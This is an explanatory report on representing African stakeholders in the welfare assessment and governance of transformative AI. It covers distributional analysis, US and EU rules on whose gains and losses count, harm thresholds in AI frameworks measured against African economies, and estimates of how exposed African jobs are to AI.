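# Representing African Stakeholders in the Governance and Welfare Assessment of Transformative AI

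## Transformative AI, welfare assessment and Africa's position

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Economists, governments and AI companies have begun to ask who would gain from it and who would lose, and governments have begun to write rules for AI in general. Most of this work happens in the United States and Europe. Africa has close to a fifth of the world's people but very few of the computers that run advanced AI, and so far it has had little say in what researchers study and what regulators require. African participation can range from supplying an economist with survey data to negotiating a text at the United Nations.

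### The terms

Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, uses bottlenecks in production to explain the comparison with the industrial revolution. Before industrialisation, land was scarce, which limited how many people an economy could feed, and labour was cheap. Machines and factories then multiplied faster than workers could, so labour became scarce and wages rose. Living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since. If AI systems could do all human cognitive work and robots the physical work, firms could buy as much labour as they wanted. Output could then grow far faster while the price of human work fell. Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated this for the United States, with transformative AI arriving after 5 or 20 years, and found that output rose more than tenfold and wages collapsed. Korinek offers these as scenarios for stress-testing policy, not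 as forecasts.

AI that did all the work of accounting, legal and software departments across most of the economy would be transformative in this sense, but a chatbot that helps a clerk answer letters faster is not. Some writers use the word more loosely, for any technology with very many applications, such as electricity or the internet.

An economy can grow while many people in it become poorer, so total growth shows little about who benefits. A distributional analysis examines how gains and losses fall across people, groups or countries. A welfare assessment is a judgement of whether people are better or worse off, made by measuring effects on them and adding these up by a stated rule.

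Suppose a European bank replaces its call centre in Nairobi with an AI system and saves $10 million a year. The dismissed workers find other jobs that pay less, and together they lose $4 million a year. Nobody else gains or loses, so the net gain is $6 million. A distributional analysis reports the gain in Europe and the loss in Kenya separately, while a welfare assessment needs a rule for combining them. If a dollar counts the same whoever has it, the change is an improvement. If a dollar counts three times as much for a call-centre worker as for a shareholder of the bank, the weighted loss is $12 million against a gain of $10 million, and the change is for the worse. If the assessor counts only people who live in Europe, the workers' loss is left out.

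It also matters here that the money crosses a border. Within one country, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek, drawing on work with Joseph Stiglitz, points out that no effective mechanism does this between countries when new technology worsens a nation's terms of trade (the price of what it sells relative to the price of what it buys).

The term "African stakeholders" covers African governments, the African Union (AU), researchers, firms, workers, civil society groups and the wider public. Their interests can conflict. *Priorities for Africa*, a Stimson Center policy brief by Tombe and Kilungu, describes one such case in Kenya, where large protests broke out in June 2024 against a bill that would have raised taxes on everyday necessities. Developers on the protesters' side built a chatbot that went through the 300-page bill clause by clause, and activists used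 AI translation to reach speakers of Kenya's many languages. Meanwhile, networks of accounts, many only weeks old, pushed pro-government hashtags with AI-generated pictures, some showing demonstrators with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. The government also ordered an internet shutdown. An organiser who invited only a Kenyan official to represent African stakeholders would hear from the government but not from the protesters or anyone else in Kenya.

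### Where Africa starts

About 1.5 billion people live in Africa. The mobile industry contributed $240 billion to the continent's economy in 2025, or 7.8% of its output, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), a news story on a report by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. That puts Africa's yearly output at about $3.1 trillion, or about $2,000 per person, roughly a seventh of the world average at market exchange rates. Many goods and services cost less in African countries, so the gap in living standards is narrower than the gap in dollar output, but still very wide.

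The International Labour Organization estimates that more than four in five African workers do informal work, meaning work outside registered firms and labour law. Market traders and motorcycle-taxi riders are typical examples. Most of their earnings do not appear in payroll or tax records.

Around 600 million Africans, nearly all of them south of the Sahara, have no electricity at home. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes AI as dependent on three older technologies (electricity, connectivity and computing) and adoption as fastest where all three are in place. It estimates that nearly four billion people worldwide lack the basics. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak data, skills, management and institutions to the constraints.

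Most Africans who are offline live within reach of a signal. Mobile broadband networks cover 92% of the continent's population, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to the GSMA's 2026 index, as reported in Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. The remaining 64%, close to a billion people, have coverage but do not use it. The GSMA attributes this gap to the price of handsets, a lack of digital skills and a shortage of local content and services. As recently as 2014, by the GSMA's count, about half the population outside the Mediterranean countries had no coverage.

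The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, gives a higher figure. Its *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) reports that 36% of people in Africa were online in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. However, the ITU's Africa region excludes Egypt and several other northern countries, which the ITU counts in its Arab States region, where 70% of people were online. Using the 36% figure for the whole continent therefore understates African internet use as the ITU measures it.

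In newer data grouped by income, ITU (2026) estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries, most of which are in Africa. The previous edition put the low-income figure at 23%, but the ITU revises earlier years' estimates with each edition, so the nine-point difference does not measure one year's growth. Connection quality also differs, with 5G networks reaching 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. A basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income in the median least developed country, compared with a global median of 1.2%.

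The most widely quoted figures on AI use are Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts this share at 17.8% worldwide and 31.3% in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. The world figure rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's next release by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The average was 28.8% in the richer "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South", and the gap had widened.

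Microsoft bases the estimates in this series on activity on its own platforms, and where it has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that this affects many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, several of which show identical values. The estimates therefore cannot be used to rank those countries against one another.

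Use also does not translate directly into income. The UN AI Panel, 40 experts (eight of them African) whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026, separates the stages in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A technology must exist, people must have access to it, firms and public bodies must adopt it in their daily work, and it must spread across the economy before output, wages or jobs change much. According to the Panel, access alone creates no economic value because adoption takes skills, data and reorganisation, all of which cost money. The figures above mostly concern access and individual use, and do not show whether a clinic in Lilongwe or a freight company in Mombasa has changed how it works.

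### Who builds AI

AI production is far more concentrated than AI use. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China had 15%. All other countries, including those in Europe and Africa, shared the remaining 10%. American institutions produced 59 of that year's notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

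Data centres, which house computers for every digital purpose, are spread more widely than AI computing power. The United States has almost half of them (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*), and Africa has 2%, according to Tombe and Kilungu. The American share rises to three-quarters when the measure is AI computing power, presumably because a count of buildings gives a bank's server room the same weight as a campus full of AI chips. Africa's share of that power is probably well below 2%.

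The concentration is even greater further up the supply chain. A single company has at least 80% of the world market at several steps: ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in manufacturing those chips, and Nvidia in designing chips for AI. Most newcomers cannot afford the last step, training frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Okolo and Raji cite a projection that the cost of training a prominent model will reach $1 billion by 2027, roughly a tenth of Malawi's annual GDP.

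Private firms made 91% of the notable models of 2025. Companies, most of them American or Chinese, therefore make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The United Nations panel concludes that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and fit with local conditions. For example, a Kenyan firm can use such a model on the day it is released without having had any say in which languages the developers tested.

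### Four countries

Continental averages hide differences between African countries as large as those between Africa and the rest of the world. The table compares four countries. The output and electricity figures are rounded from the World Bank's country statistics. The AI use figures are Microsoft's estimates for the first quarter of 2026, as reported by TechCentral, a South African technology news site. The last row is based on Okolo and Raji's list of 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or a draft AI policy by July 2025.

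| | Egypt | South Africa | Kenya | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per head, 2024 | just over $3,000 | just over $6,000 | just over $2,000 | about $500 |
| People with electricity, 2023 | practically all | almost 9 in 10 | about 3 in 4 | about 1 in 6 |
| Working-age people using generative AI | 14.8% | 23.1% | 8.7% | low even for its income and internet access |
| On the list of AI strategies and draft policies | yes | no | yes | no |

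South Africa's rate of AI use is above the world average, and Kenya's is less than half that average. Malawi's entry comes from the Microsoft report, whose analysts found that AI use there was lower than income and internet access would predict. They linked this to language, because most Malawians speak languages for which AI developers have little digital text. Wealth is therefore not the only difference that matters between countries, and a country can rank high in one row and low in another. In 2024 the GSMA rated only Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa strong in both digital development and digital policy. *报告称非洲数字化进程有进展 互联网使用鸿沟仍突出* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, said that ten countries had reached that level by November 2026. Yet Microsoft's estimate of AI use in Kenya is lower than its estimate for Nigeria, at 10.1%. South Africa has the highest use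 on the continent but is missing from the list of strategies, although its government published a policy framework for comment in 2024.

The same development in AI can therefore benefit one of these countries and be irrelevant to another. Cheaper computing power helps a bank in Johannesburg this year, but it changes nothing for a Malawian household without electricity until a power line or a solar panel arrives. AI that answers customers' calls in fluent English threatens jobs in Nairobi's call centres, while an Egyptian ministry may care more about how well the same system handles Arabic. A delegate who speaks for "Africa" on any of these matters has already chosen among these interests.

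### Where participation is possible

African stakeholders can take part in assessing welfare, in governing AI and in setting research agendas.

In a welfare assessment, early decisions limit what later ones can do. The assessor first decides whose gains and losses count (who has standing), then chooses data on work and AI use, which tend to over-represent rich countries and formal jobs. A model uses those data to estimate what AI would do to wages, prices and trade. The assessor also sets weights for how much a dollar matters to a poorer person compared with a richer one. All these decisions depend on a view of what makes a life go well, which the assessor can assume or ask people about. In the call-centre case, an assessor who has no data on the Nairobi workers will enter their loss as zero, and multiplying that by a weight of three still gives zero. African economists who join when only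 the weights are undecided cannot correct this.

In AI governance, questions about seats and votes in particular bodies make sense only after asking who may speak for African interests, who chose those representatives, and to whom they answer. These bodies include the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments and others that first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the African Union, which has had a continental AI strategy since 2024.

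Research agendas come last in this order, but they influence the rest. Funders and laboratories decide which questions to fund, which languages and settings to include in safety evaluations (tests of whether an AI system could cause serious harm), and whether anyone collects the data on informal work that the next welfare assessment will need.

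## Deciding whose gains and losses count

The first choice in an assessment is who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. This is separate from the choice of whom to consult. US agencies accept comments from abroad, so a Kenyan software firm can comment on a proposed American regulation, but the agency may still leave the firm's losses out of its estimate of net benefits. An economist in Boston can also count the gains and losses of every trader in Kisumu without consulting any of them.

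Academic economists often decide whose gains and losses count by choosing which country to model, without discussing the choice. Korinek and Suh simulated the United States, so their results leave out gains and losses to people in Africa. Governments write the choice down, which makes it easier to examine.

### The American rules

US federal agencies estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations under Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued the circular in 2003, rewrote it in November 2023 and had to return to the 2003 text in 2025.

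Under the 2003 version, agencies focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States, and report separately any effects they evaluate beyond its borders. Agencies are also asked to describe how effects fall across groups, but they have rarely done so, as officials acknowledged in an explanation of the 2023 revision that the American Economic Association posted on its website.

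The revision kept Americans at the centre and opened some routes for everyone else. In OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), the people who normally count are US citizens, wherever they live, and everyone who lives in the United States, whatever their nationality. A Kenyan nurse in Ohio has standing under this rule, and so does an American retiree in Mombasa, but the nurse's mother in Kisumu does not. An agency could describe effects on people like the mother in a supplementary analysis. It could also move them into the primary analysis, which produces the headline figure, and OMB gave four examples of when this might be appropriate:

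- effects abroad are a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are hard to measure;
- they are a stand-in for national interests such as security or diplomacy;
- counting global effects might induce other countries to regulate the same problem;
- a legal obligation requires or supports a global calculation.

In the first three cases, the mother's losses count because they reveal or advance something that matters to Americans. A rule on AI systems that could help someone build a pathogen would fit the third case well, since outbreaks cross borders and other governments might copy the rule. A rule that reduced demand for call-centre work in Nairobi would probably fit none of the three.

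American officials went furthest in climate policy. In 2021 an interagency group co-chaired by OMB concluded that the available models could not reasonably separate the damage greenhouse gases do to Americans from the damage they do to the world, and recommended using the global figure. The estimated benefit of an American emissions rule could then include avoided drought damage in Malawi.

Whether an analysis counts foreigners can change its result from a net benefit to a net cost. Suppose an agency proposes that American cloud companies run strict identity checks on foreign customers who rent AI chips. The checks cost the companies $40 million a year and spare Americans $60 million in fraud. African start-ups that cannot pass the checks lose $50 million, of which $10 million falls on their American investors. If only Americans count, the rule has a net benefit of $10 million a year (60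 − 40 − 10). If everyone counts, it has a net cost of $30 million (60 − 40 − 50). Under either version of the circular, the agency would normally lead with the first figure and report the $40 million that Africans lose in a separate analysis or not at all.

The 2023 revision also allowed agencies to use distributional weights, multipliers that make a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) examines the modelling and data problems this raises. The option alone changed little for people abroad. An agency that used the weights but counted only effects on Americans would value a dollar more highly if it went to a cashier in Ohio, but would still count nothing for the nurse's mother.

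Some specialists thought OMB had gone too far. One peer reviewer of the draft argued in *Advice on Guidance* that the primary analysis should remain focused on citizens and residents inside US borders. The reviewer also wanted any weighted estimates to be supplementary, because a single combined number can hide the separate effects on efficiency and distribution. The reviewer accepted that Americans might be willing to pay for a global approach if it made an international agreement more likely, but noted that the value of this approach would depend on uncertain negotiations and compliance.

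The revision lasted less than fifteen months. An executive order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), instructed OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular with all its appendices and reinstate the text of September 2003. The administration has been open about whom it has in mind. OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* gives the aim as putting "America—and Americans—first" and promises cost savings for Americans. (OIRA, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, is the part of OMB that reviews regulations.)

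Specialists still disagree. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), another of the eight peer reviewers, still supports updating the circular, with caveats. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, Graham and Noe (2026) expect some of the Biden-era changes to reappear, perhaps in modified form. Graham and Noe both served at OIRA from 2001 to 2006 and warn that this may bias them.

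The rules on standing, which can leave people out of cost-benefit analysis, have come to matter more as more decisions depend on that analysis. Graham and Noe point out that President Trump extended OIRA's review to the independent agencies, and that courts increasingly strike down regulations when agencies have not weighed costs against benefits.

### The European rules

European law gives people in poorer countries a stronger claim to be counted. Article 208 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to take account of development objectives in any policy likely to affect developing countries. The European Commission's guidelines for impact assessments (the studies that accompany its major proposals) put this into practice by having officials check whether a proposal could significantly affect developing countries and, if so, how.

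This difference from American practice is long-standing. OMB and the European Commission (2008) compared their systems in a joint report on trade and investment. According to *OMB and EU Discuss Regulation and International Trade*, a summary by the watchdog group Center for Effective Government, the report showed that the European system was more developed in assessing international effects and that Circular A-4 lacked clear guidance on trade and investment. That criticism concerned the 2003 text, which is now back in force.

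A duty to consider an effect is weaker than a duty to include it in the estimate of net benefits. An official can meet the first duty by noting that a rule will burden Kenyan exporters, without changing the estimate.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is a good test of the practice because it applies to developers who sell AI systems in Europe whether they are in Lagos or Lyon. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the Act examined the internal market, the uptake of AI, compliance costs, small firms, safety, fundamental rights and the environment. It appears to contain no separate estimate of effects on developing countries.

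Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels effect", in which EU standards spread to countries that had no part in writing them. They report critics' concern that the rules then fit badly with local economies and with regulators' capacity to enforce them. European officials openly hoped that the AI Act would shape rules elsewhere, so such effects were foreseeable. If the Act does shape those rules, an assessment confined to Europe leaves out any harm that a bad fit causes in Nairobi or Accra.

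### Harm thresholds

A definition of harm that ignores borders can still leave out people in poor countries if it counts only losses above a certain size. AI developers and legislators use such thresholds to define the disasters they want to prevent. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) compares several. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and Anthropic's thresholds are similar. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. New York's RAISE Act starts at 100 people or $1 billion.

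Ireri and colleagues object that most African countries could not recover from losses as large as the companies' dollar figures. Damage of $200 billion would be about 150% of Kenya's yearly output and 6% of Britain's. Kenya has about $10 billion in foreign reserves and would probably need an international bailout lasting decades, while Britain has $175 billion in reserves, insurance and easy access to credit. Ireri and colleagues propose replacing the dollar figure with 5% of a country's GDP, which they consider low enough that a country could probably recover and high enough to exclude lesser harms. For São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, that comes to about $40 million.

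The table applies three of these thresholds to hypothetical disasters in which nobody is hurt. It assumes yearly output of about $11 billion in Malawi (2024), $130 billion in Kenya and $250 billion in Nigeria (2024), and takes $200 billion as the low end of "hundreds of billions". It also assumes that all the losses are property damage and that the AI system's role meets each framework's other conditions.

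| Damage | Share of yearly output | OpenAI | SB 53 | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 million in Malawi | about 7% | no | no | yes |
| $2 billion in Kenya | about 1.5% | no | yes | no |
| $8 billion in Kenya | about 6% | no | yes | yes |
| $8 billion in Nigeria | about 3% | no | yes | no |
| $20 billion in Nigeria | about 8% | no | yes | yes |

OpenAI's threshold covers none of them. Even damage equal to Kenya's annual GDP would fall short. For an economy the size of Britain's, however, 5% of GDP is $180 billion, so the companies' figure is close to what the proposed rule would give for a large, rich country.

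The proposed 5% rule compares less favourably with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, which equals 5% of a $20 billion economy. Roughly half of Africa's countries have economies smaller than that, and for them the 5% rule is more sensitive. In larger economies, including Kenya's and Nigeria's, it would miss disasters that California's threshold would count. An evaluator could use whichever figure is lower.

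A threshold set as a share of GDP also rises with population, so it doesn't track poverty. Output per person in Nigeria is about half of Kenya's, yet Nigeria's threshold is nearly twice as high because many more people live there. Ireri and colleagues justify the rule as a way to find disasters from which a state could not recover, and it suits that aim better than it measures how badly the victims fare. The rule can also miss losses spread over several countries. An AI failure that cost ten economies of Malawi's size $300 million each would do $3 billion of damage without reaching 5% of GDP in any of them.

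The kind of loss also matters. If a faulty AI system shut down mobile payments in Kenya for two weeks, traders would lose income, but little property would be damaged. The 5% rule covers economic loss in general, while SB 53's wording is narrower.

Thresholds for deaths and injuries do not depend on income. If an AI system's failure killed 60 people in a Malawian hospital, it would exceed SB 53's threshold, just as it would in California. Ireri and colleagues mostly keep the companies' figure of thousands of people, but would also count hundreds killed or gravely injured within weeks. The dollar thresholds therefore matter mainly for disasters with few direct casualties, such as failures of payment systems, power grids or crop advice.

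### Policy priorities and the questions researchers ask

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims for faster innovation, more American AI infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. The first article of the EU's AI Act lists its goals as the functioning of the internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Goals like these lead officials in Washington to ask which American jobs are at risk and whether American firms will stay ahead of China's, and officials in Brussels to ask how much a small European firm must spend on compliance. These questions are sensible, but officials can answer them without data from Malawi.

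Officials with different priorities classify the risks of AI differently. The EU's AI Act ranks uses of AI from minimal to unacceptable risk. The African Union's continental strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, distinguishes environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment and unequal access to AI, and risks to African values, including the erosion of indigenous knowledge. An economist who started from the African list would have to ask whether a new data centre competes with a town for water and who has no access to AI, but could skip both questions if they started from the European list.

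Foreign funding also brings foreign priorities to Africa. In *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, Okolo (2026) contrasts Chinese firms and state programmes, which build data centres, networks and power supply, with Western funders, which favour research, ethical standards and regulation. Huawei alone has pledged more than $400 million for data centres and 5G laboratories. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States and others announced the £80 million AI for Development programme. It was meant to fund laboratories and fellowships and to help at least ten African countries draft AI laws, but little news of its progress has appeared since.

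African governments have little money of their own to counter this, and African AI start-ups raised only $14 million of the $47.8 billion that investors put into AI companies worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. Okolo warns that international declarations could press African governments to frame their strategies around the priorities of Western companies and funders. This warning is about incentives, and measuring their effect would require comparing strategies written with and without foreign money.

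### Two other explanations

Policy priorities may get too much of the blame when assessments neglect Africa. The cause might be that the data are poor, or that the people who carry out the studies live elsewhere, regardless of what governments want.

Between November 2023 and January 2025, political decisions twice changed the official American rules in Circular A-4 on counting people abroad, while African statistics and the location of economists changed little. This is partial evidence that whose gains and losses count can change without better data or a change in where economists work. Climate policy provides similar evidence, because data on climate damage in poor countries were limited, but American officials used global estimates once they had decided that global damage mattered.

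However, agencies may not count people even when instructed to. The 2003 circular already called for agencies to describe distributional effects, but for twenty years they mostly did not, even for Americans. The reviewer in *Advice on Guidance* stressed how hard it is to produce estimates for groups about which there is little evidence, so poor data can prevent an analysis that policy permits.

The availability of data depends on policy, though. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded the Demographic and Health Surveys, which are among the main sources on household living conditions in many African countries. When the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025, the surveys lost their main funder. An economist who finds no recent figures for a country in 2028 may not realize that a budget decision in Washington caused the gap.

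The available figures on where researchers work cover AI specialists, not economists. Okolo cites an estimate that Africa has 1% of the world's AI talent, and a UN analysis that found only about 5% of African AI researchers could get the computing power they needed. The example of harm thresholds suggests that location matters, because a team with most of its members at African institutions noticed that $200 billion means something different in Kenya. British and Canadian government money supported one member's part in that work, so foreign funding does not always draw attention away from Africa.

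Strong evidence shows that policy directly determines whose gains and losses count in official assessments. For academic studies, the three causes are hard to separate. An economist in Boston might study American workers because the data are good, colleagues and journal editors are interested, and American funders pay for the work. A change in official rules would alter official assessments quickly and academic studies slowly, if at all.

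### Do governments owe more to their own citizens?

Many people would defend the American rule. A government spends its citizens' taxes, compels them to obey its laws and answers to them at elections, so it owes them a special justification for what it does. It also knows their circumstances better than those of people in Malawi. If every government looks after its own population, everyone has a government looking after them. African governments reason the same way, and a Kenyan ministry's assessment of an AI policy would be unlikely to give Malawians the same standing as Kenyans.

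One reply is that a government can favour its citizens without ignoring everyone else. In the cloud example, Americans gain $10 million and Africans lose $40 million, so the rule is worthwhile only if a dollar lost by an African counts for less than 25 cents gained by an American. Someone who thinks a government should value its own citizens two or three times as highly as foreigners would still have to reject it. The usual headline figure under Circular A-4 gives effects on foreigners zero weight, which is much harder to defend than giving them less weight.

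Critics also distinguish helping from harming. Parents may spend more on their own children than on the neighbours', but they may not take the neighbours' money to do it. Similarly, a government may put its own citizens first when it hands out benefits, but it remains answerable for damage its decisions do abroad. Deciding what counts as damage is difficult. The African start-ups might say that the rule took away a service they depended on, while an American official might say that nobody had promised them American chips.

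Another objection to the idea that each state looks after its own comes from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who argued in 1988 that special duties to compatriots are general duties, owed to all people, which the world has divided among states for convenience. On that view, the division is justified only while it works. Malawi's government cannot inspect a model trained in California, tax the company that sells it or bargain alone over its safeguards. Where a state cannot protect its people from a decision made elsewhere, by Goodin's argument part of the duty falls to others, including the government that can. Defenders of national priority can answer that the remedy is aid or a treaty, and that domestic cost-benefit analysis is a poor tool for foreign policy. But treaty negotiators would also need somebody to estimate the losses the rule causes abroad.

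The argument for national priority applies only to governments. A foundation, a university economist or a UN body has no electorate to favour, and OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. An author who sets out to study "global welfare" but counts only Americans and Europeans has made a mistake, and a duty to compatriots doesn't excuse it. A government can respect that duty and still publish the loss to people abroad next to the domestic total, as the 2003 circular permits, so that readers who disagree about standing can calculate their own total.

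## Choosing data on work and AI use

An assessor who has decided to count workers in Lagos or Kisumu next needs to estimate how AI would affect their work. Direct measurements are scarce in Africa, so most studies begin with an exposure index, which scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or assist. A high score is not a forecast of job losses, because AI might replace a translator or let the same translator take on twice as much work.

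### How researchers build an exposure index

Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, score each task's exposure to AI and average the scores for each occupation. They then multiply each occupation's average by its share of a country's employment and add up the results to get the country's average exposure.

The task lists usually come from O\*NET, a database of American jobs developed by the US Department of Labor. Version 30.2 has 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that few other countries have anything as detailed.

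Scoring methods differ. Felten, Raj and Seamans rated how much ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, overlap with 52 human abilities that O\*NET links to jobs. The ability to put information in order scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the strength to lift and push scored 0.28, so a filing clerk ranks above a porter. Eloundou and colleagues instead asked whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could reduce the time a task takes.

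*Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two indices across American occupations. Both use O\*NET, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns against treating them as independent sources. The correlation also provides no evidence about accountants in Ghana, for example, because it covers only American occupations.

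### American tasks and African workers

To estimate Kenya's exposure to AI, researchers typically weight the American score for each occupation by that occupation's share of Kenyan employment. This method accounts for the different mix of occupations in the two countries, but assumes that people in the same occupation do the same work. An accountant in Ohio and one in a small Kisumu firm get the same score, even though the first may spend the day on spreadsheets and email while the second sorts paper receipts, queues at the bank and phones customers who owe money.

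Teaching has the same problem. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). At these schools, AI could take over or speed up fewer of a teacher's tasks than one would expect from the job title.

Informal work fits the categories even less well. A woman who sells vegetables, keeps her own accounts, farms a plot and looks after children may appear in a labour survey under a single occupation code. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reviews Latin American studies in which informal workers have much lower measured exposure than formal ones. Informal work is more common in African economies than in most of Latin America, so the effect on average exposure could be larger, but those studies cannot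 show how large.

Lewandowski and colleagues measured how much local tasks affect estimates of exposure. They chose 18 questions from an international survey of what workers do in their jobs, such as how often they use email, read manuals or do physical work. They used American answers to estimate how these activities relate to the O\*NET abilities, then applied the same relationship to workers in 53 countries. When they assumed American tasks, average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, here among American workers.) With local tasks, the gap grew to 0.8. Differences in tasks within occupations explained 78% of the variation between countries, so earlier studies had overestimated exposure in poorer ones.

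This correction has gaps where African data are scarcest. The surveys from most of the poorer countries date from 2012 to 2014 and cover only towns and cities, so the researchers left farmers out in every country. For another 55 countries, mostly low- and middle-income, they had no survey of tasks and predicted exposure from output per head, internet use and similar national figures. Because the low scores in those countries result partly from low income, they are not independent evidence that poor countries are less exposed.

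### The latest figures for Africa

The International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank have moved away from O\*NET. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) uses an ILO index based on nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's national list of occupations. The task scores combine a survey of 1,640 workers with expert review and AI modelling. Like O\*NET, the index is not based on African tasks, but it records how much scores vary within an occupation. AI is more likely to replace workers in occupations where nearly all tasks score high, and to help them where only some do.

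In data covering 135 countries, about 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to AI, compared with about 15% in low-income ones. In Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, the share is 10% or less. Most exposed workers in low-income countries hold jobs that AI could assist, and under 3% of all workers there hold jobs it could largely automate.

Gmyrek and colleagues then asked which of these workers have internet access. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed but only a tenth of the people in them are online, so 1.2% of all workers have both an exposed job and the internet access needed to use the technology. Shop assistants make up 5.1% of employment in Guinea-Bissau and 6.7% in Poland. Nearly all of those in Poland are online, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau.

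The people whose jobs AI could automate are much more likely to have internet access. Among graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% are in such jobs, and 72% of that group have internet access. Many are clerks and other office staff with some of the better jobs in their countries. Poor internet access would therefore delay the gains from AI more than the losses.

The researchers then adjusted for what workers do in each country, and Ghana's score was among those that fell sharply. The adjustment is rough because so many workers in the poorer countries had not answered questions, such as those on reading, that the researchers inferred most tasks from how people used computers. An office worker in Accra who reads paper contracts all day would probably be classed as reading little.

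The International Monetary Fund (IMF) kept the O\*NET-based index of Felten and colleagues and added a measure of how much human oversight each job needs. In *Unlocking the Potential*, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) used this method to class 77% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa as low-exposure (compared with about 45% in Europe), 13% as at significant risk of replacement, and 10% as likely to benefit. They acknowledge that the method assumes jobs involve similar tasks across countries, but they do not correct for this.

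These sources disagree on whether AI could assist more jobs than it replaces. The IMF estimates that more African jobs are at risk of replacement than are likely to benefit. The ILO and World Bank estimate that in low-income countries, AI could assist about four times as many jobs as it could automate. Part of the difference arises because the IMF figure includes richer countries such as South Africa. The rest comes from how each team separates jobs AI could assist from jobs it could replace. The IMF divides exposed jobs at the midpoint of its oversight measure, a statistically convenient cutoff that has no special meaning for individual workers. An assessment that uses only one of the two estimates should say which, because the choice can reverse its conclusion.

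Coverage is also less complete than the number of countries suggests. The ILO and World Bank exposure estimates cover countries with 89% of employment in sub-Saharan Africa, but the countries with internet data account for only 21%. Ten African countries have internet data, and the access figures for four of them (Ethiopia, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe) come from a statistical model. Kenya and Egypt are among the 135 countries with exposure estimates but have no internet data, and South Africa and Malawi are in neither set.

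### A worked example

Suppose a country has 60% of its workers in farming, 30% in informal services and 10% in offices. The table shows its average exposure, calculated first from the scores alone and then counting only workers who can get online.

| Group | Share of workers | Exposure | Contribution to average | Share online | Contribution after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 60% | 0.05 | 0.030 | 20% | 0.006 |
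| Informal services | 30% | 0.2 | 0.060 | 40% | 0.024 |
| Offices | 10% | 0.7 | 0.070 | 80% | 0.056 |
| All workers | 100% | | 0.16 | | about 0.09 |

Adjusting for access cuts the average almost in half. It also raises office workers' share of the total from 44% to 65%, although they are only a tenth of the workforce. The adjusted average therefore depends heavily on the office score, which is the score most likely to be based on American tasks. If the score for local office work were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the adjusted average would fall to 0.07.

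The calculation assumes that people with internet access do the same work as others in their group. Traders who are online probably handle more orders and accounts than those who are not, and if so, 0.09 is too low.

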